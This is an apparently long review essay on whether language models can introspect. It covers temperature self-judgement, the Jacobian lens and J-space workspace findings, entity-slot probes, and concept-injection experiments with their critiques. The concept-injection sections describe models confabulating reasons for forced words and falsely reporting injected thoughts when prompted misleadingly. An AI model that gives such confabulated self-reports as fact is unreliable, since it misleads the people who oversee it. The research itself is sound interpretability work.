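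At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged the temperature low. At 1.5, it wrote a strange sentence about hordes stampeding for love and judged the temperature high. The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the judgement, which is the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires. Comșa and Shanahan were illustrating the definition and didn't measure how often Gemini was right.

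Song and colleagues had two GPT-4 models and two newer Gemini models write "crazy" or "factual" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judge whether the temperature was high or low. The subject of the sentence affected the answers, though less than whether the sentence was supposed to be crazy or factual. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game, than after writing about elephants. When Song and colleagues kept only sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, the models did no better than chance.

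The disagreement is partly about what introspection should be useful for. Comșa and Shanahan note that a model could carry out the same reasoning in a hidden monologue before it answers. Song and colleagues reply that this would give no practical benefit, since anyone else could prompt the model for a sentence and judge the temperature from that. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, so the existence of exact equivalents would not by itself rule out introspection.

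A model could also infer something about its format from its own output. If it often confused Tuesday with Wednesday but rarely with Saturday, it might conclude that its codes for neighbouring days are similar. Psychologists reasoned the same way when they inferred from people's mistakes that memory for words depends on sound. But an outsider could study the same mistakes, and neither the outsider nor the model could use them to detect a difference in format that doesn't affect the output.

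The encoding could affect the report through a causal link inside the network, without the model having to read its own words. For example, part of the network might compare the codes for several days and make the model more likely to report a circle if Tuesday's code was closer to Wednesday's than to Saturday's. If training later replaced the circle with separate codes but left the comparison unchanged, the report would change too. Rotating the circle would not change the report, which would remain correct because a rotated circle is still a circle. Such a mechanism is possible in principle, but it could fail if someone changed the comparison along with the code.

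Researchers looking for a link of this kind have to rule out inferences from visible text. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. Some models were near-twins that differed only in their random starting weights. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a near-twin. If McCann's finding applies to these models, the near-twins also had very different coordinates.

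To rule out the visible text as an explanation, Aoki and colleagues told four open models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the models received a score from a probe on their activations, which measured, for instance, how positive the activations were. They had to raise the score without being told what it measured. Some effects were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent. In the main test of positive and negative sentiment, the activations became more positive even when the score rewarded negativity or was random. The experiment tested control rather than reporting, but reliable success would have required the models to use information about their activations that an observer couldn't get from the text.

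**Interpretability tools.** A model that can run programs could load a copy of its own weights, feed in the word "Tuesday" and print the activation. It could then report the exact coordinates, or plot the activations for all seven days and look for a circle. Unlike the other routes, this could lead a model and its rotated equivalent to give different reports. The two networks still respond identically to identical text, but their weight files contain different numbers. The program would therefore print (3, 4) for one and (−4, 3) for the other, and each model could copy the correct coordinates into its report. An engineer with the same file and program would get the same result with the same amount of computation, so the model would not be introspecting by Song and colleagues' definition.

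## Which representations a model can report

A representation's format can affect a report through a causal link inside the network only if the representation itself affects the report. Much of what a language model computes may have little influence on what it can say about itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Anthropic's Claude models for the representations that do. They found that such representations account for a small share of the network's activity, and that a model can use information in one form while its reports depend on another form of it.

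### The Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, converts an activation from a middle layer into scores for tokens as if it had come from the last layer. This works fairly well near the end of the network but often produces gibberish in earlier layers, because they encode information differently. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for the difference by measuring how the activations in each layer affect the model's later output.

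Suppose we add a tiny amount to one number in an activation. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final activations, both at the same text position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. If adding 0.01 to the third number in a middle layer raises the seventh number in the last layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables:

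J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and text position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. E stands for the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read an activation, they multiply it by this averaged table and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is normalisation, W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

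The average removes effects that are specific to one prompt. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, and its representation of a spider makes it more likely to say "8". In a prompt about phobias, the same representation would make other words more likely. Over many unrelated prompts these effects mostly cancel out, leaving the representation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

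On the legs prompt, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8".

### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, a direction that makes the model more likely to output that token. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so every activation is probably some combination of lens vectors, and being one doesn't distinguish an activation from any other.

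To see how Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this, imagine activations with only two numbers, and lens vectors for "soccer", "rugby" and "piano" that point in three different directions on a flat sheet. We can reach every point on the sheet by adding and subtracting any amounts of these vectors, but only the points on three lines leading out from the centre if we use one vector at a time, in positive amounts.

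The J-space is the equivalent of those three lines. It contains the activations that a few lens vectors can produce in positive amounts, and Gurnee and colleagues usually allow no more than 25 vectors at once. They chose this number because, in the middle layers, adding a further lens vector typically improved the fit no more than adding a random direction would. Most activations aren't in the J-space, but each has a nearest point in it:

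activation = J-space component + remainder

The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the J-space occupies a tenth of the network's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information. The same numbers carry both the J-space component and the remainder, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment.

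The lens's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next token. The abstract concepts appear in the layers between, which Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace.

### Splitting a concept in two

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the soccer vector in the activations with an equal amount of the rugby vector and changed nothing else. The model now said it had thought of rugby.

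Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that if the J-space only recorded decisions made elsewhere, it would be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Changing the J-space would then not have changed the model's answer. But Gurnee and colleagues built the lens by looking for directions that affect the model's words, so it isn't surprising that these directions did. Directions outside the J-space might also represent the same concept and affect the answer just as much.

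To check, they needed a representation of each concept that didn't come from the lens. They gave the model prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", recorded the activation just before its response, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then found the combination of 16 lens vectors that best matched it. This combination, the J-space component, typically contained only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

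The researchers repeated the swap with each part separately, after scaling every change to the same size. They counted a trial as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What they swapped | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% |

The last row reports a test of whether the remainder had its small effect through the J-space. Later layers might have detected rugby in the remainder and then added the rugby lens vector. To prevent this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each relevant lens vector was present in an unaltered run, then held those amounts fixed at every layer and position while swapping the remainder. With the J-space clamped in this way, swapping the remainder had no effect on the answer.

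Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version with concept injection. They told the model that a researcher might inject a thought about a particular word, and asked whether it detected one. When they added the "lightning" lens vector throughout the user's question, the model reported a thought about lightning. The word "lightning" didn't appear earlier in its response, so the vector had not simply made the model output it at the first opportunity.

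Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected concept on most trials. The J-space components worked nearly as well as the pure lens vectors, while the remainders produced few reports even at several times the strength, and almost none with the J-space clamped. The reports depended on a small set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between text positions. In the workspace layers, disabling the 1% of heads that best carried J-space content cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

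The J-space component also affects the model's answers when the model never states the concept. On 90 questions with an unspoken step, like the one about spiders, swapping the J-space component of the hidden concept's representation redirected the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation redirected it 28% of the time, but only 6% when the J-space was held fixed. So the directions the lens found do more than make the model produce particular words.

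It is less clear that the two parts of a concept vector have the same content. The activation before an answer to "Tell me about soccer" might also contain information about how such answers usually begin, and that information would probably end up in the remainder. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes repeating the injection experiment with both parts. When only the remainder was injected, the model reported that nothing had been injected, but a second model, trained to describe activations in words, could name the concept. The result is informal, but it suggests that the remainder contains information about the concept that the model can't report.

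### Information that a model uses but doesn't report

Better evidence comes from tasks that require the same information for different purposes. When a text has lines of roughly equal width, a model that continues it has to track the length of each line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages. When the model only had to continue them, it broke its lines at about the right width, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing any lens values in the forties to the corresponding values in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

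They then asked the model how long a line was. For one passage it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same change now made it answer "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and the change made it answer "S" instead. The model had been using the line length all along, but the length entered the J-space only when a question required it.

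Parts of speech gave a similar result. One passage stopped where the next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked to predict the word, it chose "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it was asked what part of speech the word would be, it answered correctly, and the lens showed words for "adjective" at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, most English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but they may never have thought about the order of adjectives until someone asks.

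In another experiment, the language of a passage was represented in the J-space throughout, but only some tasks used that information. The model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question that followed. The model said "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. Its answer for the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc.

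But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. If the model had only one representation of the language and used it for every task, the swap should have disrupted its writing too.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed one representation without the other. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine it was Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the lens. They had also trained a probe to recognise real Python from the activations without their J-space component, and its output hardly changed. The opposite happened with a sentence that really was in the past tense. The probe for tense responded strongly, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

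### Two codes for one fact

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a related division in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. If a model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", its activations at the words about Alice contain the information that she is tall. Its activations at the words about Bob also contain the information that Alice is tall, but in a different code.

Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes on 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. The probes learned one code for the character the text was currently describing and another for the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The two codes used nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between the probes' weights.

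The codes also differed by more than a rotation. A rotation would have left the similarities between traits unchanged, but the patterns of similarity in the two slots had a correlation of only 0.34.

To find out which code the model used, they copied activations from a prompt in which Alice was tall into one in which she was funny and nobody was tall. They then asked the model whether anyone in the second prompt was tall. Copying the activations at Alice's words made "yes" more likely, but copying those at Bob's words had almost no effect, even though a probe could read Alice's height from them. They got the same pattern when they asked for the tall character's name.

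The model used the prior-entity slot to answer some questions, such as who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits, but not to answer a direct question about Alice.

This may explain why models struggle when they have to link one word to several others at once. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the sentences "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," where "food" has to be linked to two people and two actions. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance at saying who prepared or consumed what, and several much larger models often made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got even the difficult version right, so newer models may have a way around the problem.

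Gurnee and colleagues cite this work as a parallel to their own, because in both cases a model can answer questions from one representation of a fact but not from another. However, Bogdan and Lindsey's slots differ in more than format. They are at different places in the text, and the model may look for Alice's traits only at Alice's words. Their contents may also differ, with one representing "this character is tall" and the other "the previous character is tall". The evidence on aphantasia had the same problem, because people who reported different experiences may have been representing different things.

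### What a report reveals about the code

These experiments make it likely that the way a network encodes a content affects whether the model can report it. The relevant difference is in how a representation relates to the parts of the network that read it, not in its exact coordinates. If we rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, the lens vectors would rotate too, and the same concepts would still be in the J-space.

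A report can therefore carry some information about encoding. Suppose the J-space component and the remainder of a lightning vector have the same content. Injecting the J-space component usually leads the model to report lightning, and injecting the remainder usually doesn't. In the earlier notation, I(R; F | C, X) is then greater than zero, because the report changes with the encoding while the content and prompt stay the same. Someone who knew about the J-space could infer from the answer "lightning" that the concept had probably been in it.

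But the model has reported only lightning, not that the concept was a combination of word-linked directions. When the concept is encoded the other way, the model fails to mention lightning and doesn't describe that encoding either. Like the drunk man's slurred speech, its answer reveals something it doesn't state. The swap experiments are good evidence that the model can report content, the first of the four grades, but give no support to the claim that it can report the coding scheme.

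Some words in the J-space could be mistaken for descriptions of format. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange", but also "thinking", "imagine" and "imagery". A model that drew on these words might say it was picturing an orange. But the lens finds "imagery" the same way it finds "orange", as a direction that makes the model likely to say that word, so its presence is no evidence that the model represents the orange with anything like a picture.

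If "circle" appeared in the J-space when someone asked a model how it encodes the days of the week, the word might also have come from the model's training data and not from its own code for the days. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether a model's code can determine which words enter the J-space, and they don't yet know what causes any representation to enter it.

A model that said it thinks in words might still be partly right. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English word "big" appeared in the lens before the model answered in Chinese, and swapping "big" for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This is better evidence for thinking in English than the shopper got from noticing her inner speech, because the swap shows that the representation affected the answer.

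Even so, the evidence came from the lens, not from the model's self-reports. The lens can only find words, since it has one vector for each token and no others. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the workspace may contain more than the J-space. If it does consist mainly of words, they suggest, this may be because a language model can only produce words. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

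### Limits of the lens

Each lens vector stands for a single token, so the lens handles longer expressions badly, showing "blackmail" as "black" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. A concept without a one-token name could therefore fall largely in the remainder even if the model can report it. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by building vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's average activation just before each word would appear. These vectors could pick out "photosynthesis", for which the Jacobian lens showed only "phot", but they sometimes showed the final answer and missed the steps before it.

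The lens also lists concepts without showing how they are related. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has connected them into the thought that spiders have eight legs. At some positions the highest-ranked words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is noise or meaningful content that nobody has recognised. They also don't know whether the early layers lack reportable content or encode it in a form the lens can't detect.

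Swaps don't always work either. In a test of whether one representation could serve many purposes, replacing one country, month, animal or number with another produced the expected answer on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked on 42 of 48 trials at ordinary strength, but number swaps never did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them with directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

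The neuroscientist Erik Hoel criticises the work more broadly in a newsletter article, *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*. He objects that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that open models don't show a clear division into early, workspace and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens recovers much of this structure, though less reliably, and that they chose the boundary between the workspace and the last layers partly after looking at the results. Hoel's objections count against treating the workspace as a sharply defined region in all models, but they don't explain why the two parts of a concept vector had such different effects on Claude's answers.

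Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was more positive in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited. He accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens can read it. He expects the lens to have limits but to be useful in practice, for example in suggesting explanations for a model's unusual behaviour. He also replicated some of the findings on an open model.

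### Comparison with human access

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. The person can then talk about it, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

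Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of this theory, discussed the findings with Anthropic before publication. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They point out that the model can report its contents and reason flexibly with them, while routine processing goes on without them. They compare the line-length result to information moving from automatic processing into conscious access when a person needs it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

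Dehaene and Naccache think human introspection is genuine but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. They cite choice blindness as one example of people misunderstanding their own minds. They suspect the J-space has a similar limit, though they say the evidence is still thin. That would fit Ericsson and Simon's account of human reports.

People can usually hold three or four things in mind, whereas the model's workspace has about 25 lens vectors active at once, many of which stand for related words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

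Dehaene and Naccache's theory also predicts that the brain has special neurons with long fibres for sharing information, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of activity, but a transformer passes through its layers only once for each token, though it can read back the words it has written.

Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of two country names to test whether content enters the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter human awareness. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about a third of the way through the network, the activations usually settled on one country or the other.

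Dehaene and Naccache do draw one conclusion about format from the fact that only a few lens vectors are strongly active at any moment. They would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They believe that human conscious thought also relies on a symbol-like code. If they are right, people and language models may encode the thoughts they can report in partly similar ways. But Dehaene and Naccache inferred this from measurements of activity, since neither people nor Claude had reported it.

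## Detecting the strength, place and direction of activations

When Gurnee and colleagues injected a "lightning" vector into Claude, the model reported what the vector was about. The experimenter also chooses the vector's strength, the layer it is added to and the words at which it is added. A model might be able to report some of these facts too, and the experimenter could check whether it was right. Such reports would belong to grade 3, which covers the strength and location of a vehicle.

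### How concept injection works

Lindsey's experiment begins with a concept vector. Like Gurnee and colleagues' vector for soccer, the one for bread is a difference between activations:

v = a_bread − average(a_other words)

The experimenter then adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model processes a different prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation without the injection, and α sets the injection's strength. If h is (3, 4), v is (0.5, 1) and α is 2, the new activation is (4, 6). Later layers then compute with the new activation.

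As Gurnee and colleagues did in their version, Lindsey first tells the model that experimenters may plant a thought in its activations. Lindsey then asks if it notices one and, if so, what the subject is. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector taken from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

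Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written the concept can infer the thought from its own text. In one late-layer trial, Opus 4.1 said that it detected nothing, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in its next sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. It could have reached the new answer from the text alone, as any reader could.

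Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting a thought.

The injection's strength had to fall within a fairly narrow range for the model to detect it. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answer. With a strong "dust" vector, for example, it said there was a faint speck of dust. Its answers depended on strength, but nobody asked it how strong the injection was. It did call one thought "overly intense", which sounds like a report of strength, but Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments, and the experiment had no way to check them.

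Injections might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. At the strength used in the main experiment, Opus 4.1 did not say yes any more often. A vector for bread might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be the easiest way to raise the subject. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread without claiming to detect a thought about it, but it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

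Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, did no better than chance and often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an answer can depend on where in a conversation a vector was injected, even if the answer doesn't mention the place. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while Claude read the original sentence, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced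 reply did not have this effect.

### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Neither model claimed to detect anything in trials without an injection.

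About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. The model seems to have detected that something had happened and then filled in a common, concrete word. If it had vague access to the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be closer, such as "cake" when the concept was bread.

Lederman and Mahowald found that they could change how often Qwen identified the injected concept without much changing how often it detected an injection. In the original set-up, the model replies "Ok" to the explanation of the experiment. When they replaced "Ok" with the injected concept, such as "Bread", Qwen became much better at naming it, and at one layer its success rate rose from 6% to 24%. Detection improved less. When they stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, detection stayed about the same, but Qwen named the right concept much less often, especially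 if the injection was in a later layer.

Wrong guesses also appeared earlier than correct guesses, typically about 12 words into an answer, compared with up to about 43 words on average for one of the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an injection without detecting its content, and that the continuing injection later pushes the answer towards the correct word.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) relates this problem to what Morris and Plunkett, in a 2025 forum post, call causal bypassing, in which an intervention can produce a correct-looking report without acting through the state the report describes. Suppose a drug raises a man's temperature and, separately, makes him say "I feel hot". His statement would be true, but he would have said it even if the drug had failed to raise his temperature.

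A bread vector is a little like this drug, because it makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any answer. The risk is at least as great with vectors from the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues chose for their effect on the model's words. Lindsey's rule that the model must say it detects an injected thought before naming it partly addresses this risk, because a push towards "bread" doesn't by itself explain why the model would report a detection.

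A model could still report an injected thought without having detected it. Lederman and Mahowald asked their models whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, injection made the models say yes to this as often as to questions about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of usable answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, it claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than it agreed to any of these other suggestions. The difference is evidence of some real detection, but a large share of the yes answers probably occurred because injection made the model more willing to accept odd suggestions.

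### Which injection is stronger

Hahami and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They labelled a sentence such as "The door opens slowly" as sentence 1, added a concept vector only at its words, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought there. They compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO".

Without an injection, "NO" was ahead by 3.96. In one early-layer setting, the injection moved the scores 3.19 towards "YES". This would leave "NO" slightly ahead on average, but an analysis that corrected for the model's initial preference gave 97% accuracy. But the same injection moved the scores by 3.22 when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The shift towards "YES" was therefore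 not evidence that this model detected the injection.

They then asked a question that a general bias towards yes wouldn't help the model answer. They added the same concept vector to two sentences at different strengths, such as 3 and 7, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. Then they swapped the strengths and asked again. A model that always chose the first sentence, or always chose the one about a door, would be wrong half the time.

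Llama was correct 83% of the time when the injection was at layer 3. It did worse when the strengths were closer together, such as 3 and 5. It did no better than chance with injections beyond layer 10. In another test, Hahami and colleagues altered one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model was correct up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but again only with injections in early layers.

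They also looked for the mechanism, using a version with five sentences. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention most to the altered sentence. The correct sentence number then emerged gradually, ranking first under the logit lens 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance itself faded. A vector added at a late layer has few layers left to influence the choice.

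This is the best evidence so far for an untrained report of grade 3. When the strengths are swapped while the concept and the two sentences stay the same, the model's answer changes to match. I(R; F | C, X) is therefore greater than zero in the notation of the encoding test, where F is the relative strength of the injections. Unlike slurred speech, the answer also states the fact it carries information about.

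But a simpler possible explanation is that a stronger injection draws more attention to a sentence, making that sentence's number a more likely answer to many questions. An obvious control would be to repeat the injections and ask "Which sentence is more important?" If the model picked the same sentence, its answers would show that strength affects its choices, but not that it can report strength. Hahami and colleagues asked unrelated questions as a control for the yes/no test but describe no such control for the comparison.

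Changing a vector's strength might also change the content. The model may represent a sentence with a strong "dust" vector as being more about dust, and so compare topics rather than vehicles. Another test could use vectors for different concepts, or compare an injected sentence with one that really is about dust.

Even if the model does report strength, it reports only which injection is stronger, not by how much. The experimenters had also written most of the answer, leaving only the sentence number to fill in. The model identified places in the text, whereas the example of a grade 3 report at the start, "The Tuesday signal is strong and sits in the middle layers", also names a part of the network. None of these experiments asked a model which layer had been altered.

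### Signals that fade before the answer

A model may carry information about an injection even when it denies noticing one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one exchange and removed them before asking about the injection in the next. A transformer stores some results of its attention calculations for earlier words to avoid repeating them. The experimenters had fixed the wording of the first exchange, so only these stored results could carry a trace of the injection.

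When they simply asked the model whether they had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document that explained how information about earlier activations could reach the answer, and included the summary of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The logit lens showed a much stronger "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64, which then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in trials where their models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

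Other results make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to introspect. The best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question about whether any concept seemed particularly salient, preceded by meaningless filler text. The document also lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Nobody knows exactly why accuracy depends on the prompt.

In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered Qwen's activations but told it that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. Qwen did about as well as when they told it the truth. They suggest that the model can't tell which kind of change they made. If so, it can notice an effect of the injection without knowing what kind of thing in the network changed.

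In their control questions with obvious factual answers, injection shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. But for confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised that probability by as much as 25.8 points, and with some prompts the shift was larger than for the questions about injection.

Qwen could also often identify the concept from a list of nine. With the most successful prompt, a reading near the last layer gave the right answer almost every time for "programming", 89% of the time for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". This seems to conflict with the view that detection doesn't depend on content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish recognising a concept from being more likely to produce it. The answers were numbers from a shuffled list, so the vector couldn't have worked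 just by making the word "death" more likely, but it could have drawn the model to that item on the list, which would be another case of causal bypassing.

Training can make detection more reliable. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Rivera, who fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters to detect injections. They caution that high accuracy after such training may come from a learned shortcut. Singh and colleagues leave fine-tuned models out of their own tests because the training may build a mechanism for this one task and reveal little about what the model could do before.

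### Injected thoughts and odd prompts

A model that can tell that something has been injected, but not what, may be responding to either the content or the vehicle, depending on what makes the injection stand out. Suppose an experimenter injects the concept of bread into a conversation about tax. If the model notices only that bread is out of place in that conversation, it is responding to content. But the activation might also be an unusual pattern of numbers, whatever it is about, and a model that noticed this would be responding to a property of the vehicle.

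Random vectors help to separate sensitivity to the activation pattern itself from sensitivity to what it represents, since they presumably aren't about anything in particular. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 claimed to detect a thought on 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, although these had to be much stronger than the concept vectors. The negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. In both cases the model named apparently unrelated words, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". This suggests that it is partly sensitive to the pattern itself. But what the vector represents seems to matter too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got almost no effect from random noise in Qwen, and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

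Lindsey suggests that the model may have an anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from those expected in the context. Singh and colleagues tested whether such a detector would respond only to changes in activations. They added a "gaslight condition", in which they told the model, without injecting anything, that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

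Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much like Claude in the original test. They rarely claimed to detect an injection in ordinary trials and often did after a real one. But they also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues then asked the models whether the prompt had been altered, the activations had been altered, or there had been no intervention. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original result and also failed when given the three options.

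These models may respond to real irregularities in their processing, but when one outputs "I detect an injected thought", the evidence supports only the weaker claim that something is unusual. Similarly, a smoke alarm that also goes off during hot showers responds to the air, but we shouldn't conclude from its sound that there is a fire.

One reply is that knowing a state doesn't require knowing where it came from. A woman can know she has a headache without knowing whether wine or lack of sleep caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could likewise monitor its own states without being able to tell their source, and that a simple detector could identify the source without monitoring anything. Their experiment therefore shows that success in the original test doesn't establish that a model tracks changes to its activations in particular, but not that the models lack introspection.

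They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a word while Claude read an unrelated sentence. Opus 4.1 could often name the injected word when asked what it was thinking about, and repeat the sentence exactly when asked to. So it didn't mistake the injected word for part of the text. But copying a sentence is easier than judging whether an odd thought came from a prompt or from a change to the network.

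Identifying what kind of process produces the reports will probably require examining the network itself. Singh and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 study by Macar and colleagues, as a first step towards finding a monitoring process separate from the model's ordinary processing.

### Learning to report a direction

All of these experiments put something unusual into the network, but neurofeedback uses activations that arise normally. In the human version, a person lies in a scanner and sees a score calculated from her brain activity. The score might measure how strongly she responds to pictures of spiders, and she tries to lower it without anyone telling her how.

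Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this for language models. They took sentences about everyday moral and immoral behaviour, recorded the model's activations for each one, and chose a direction in the space of activations. They then calculated how far each activation lies along that direction:

score = h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

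If the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The researchers labeled sentences with high scores 1 and those with low scores 0. They gave the model a series of labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one, without telling it what the labels meant. To succeed, the model had to infer from the examples which sentences produced high scores.

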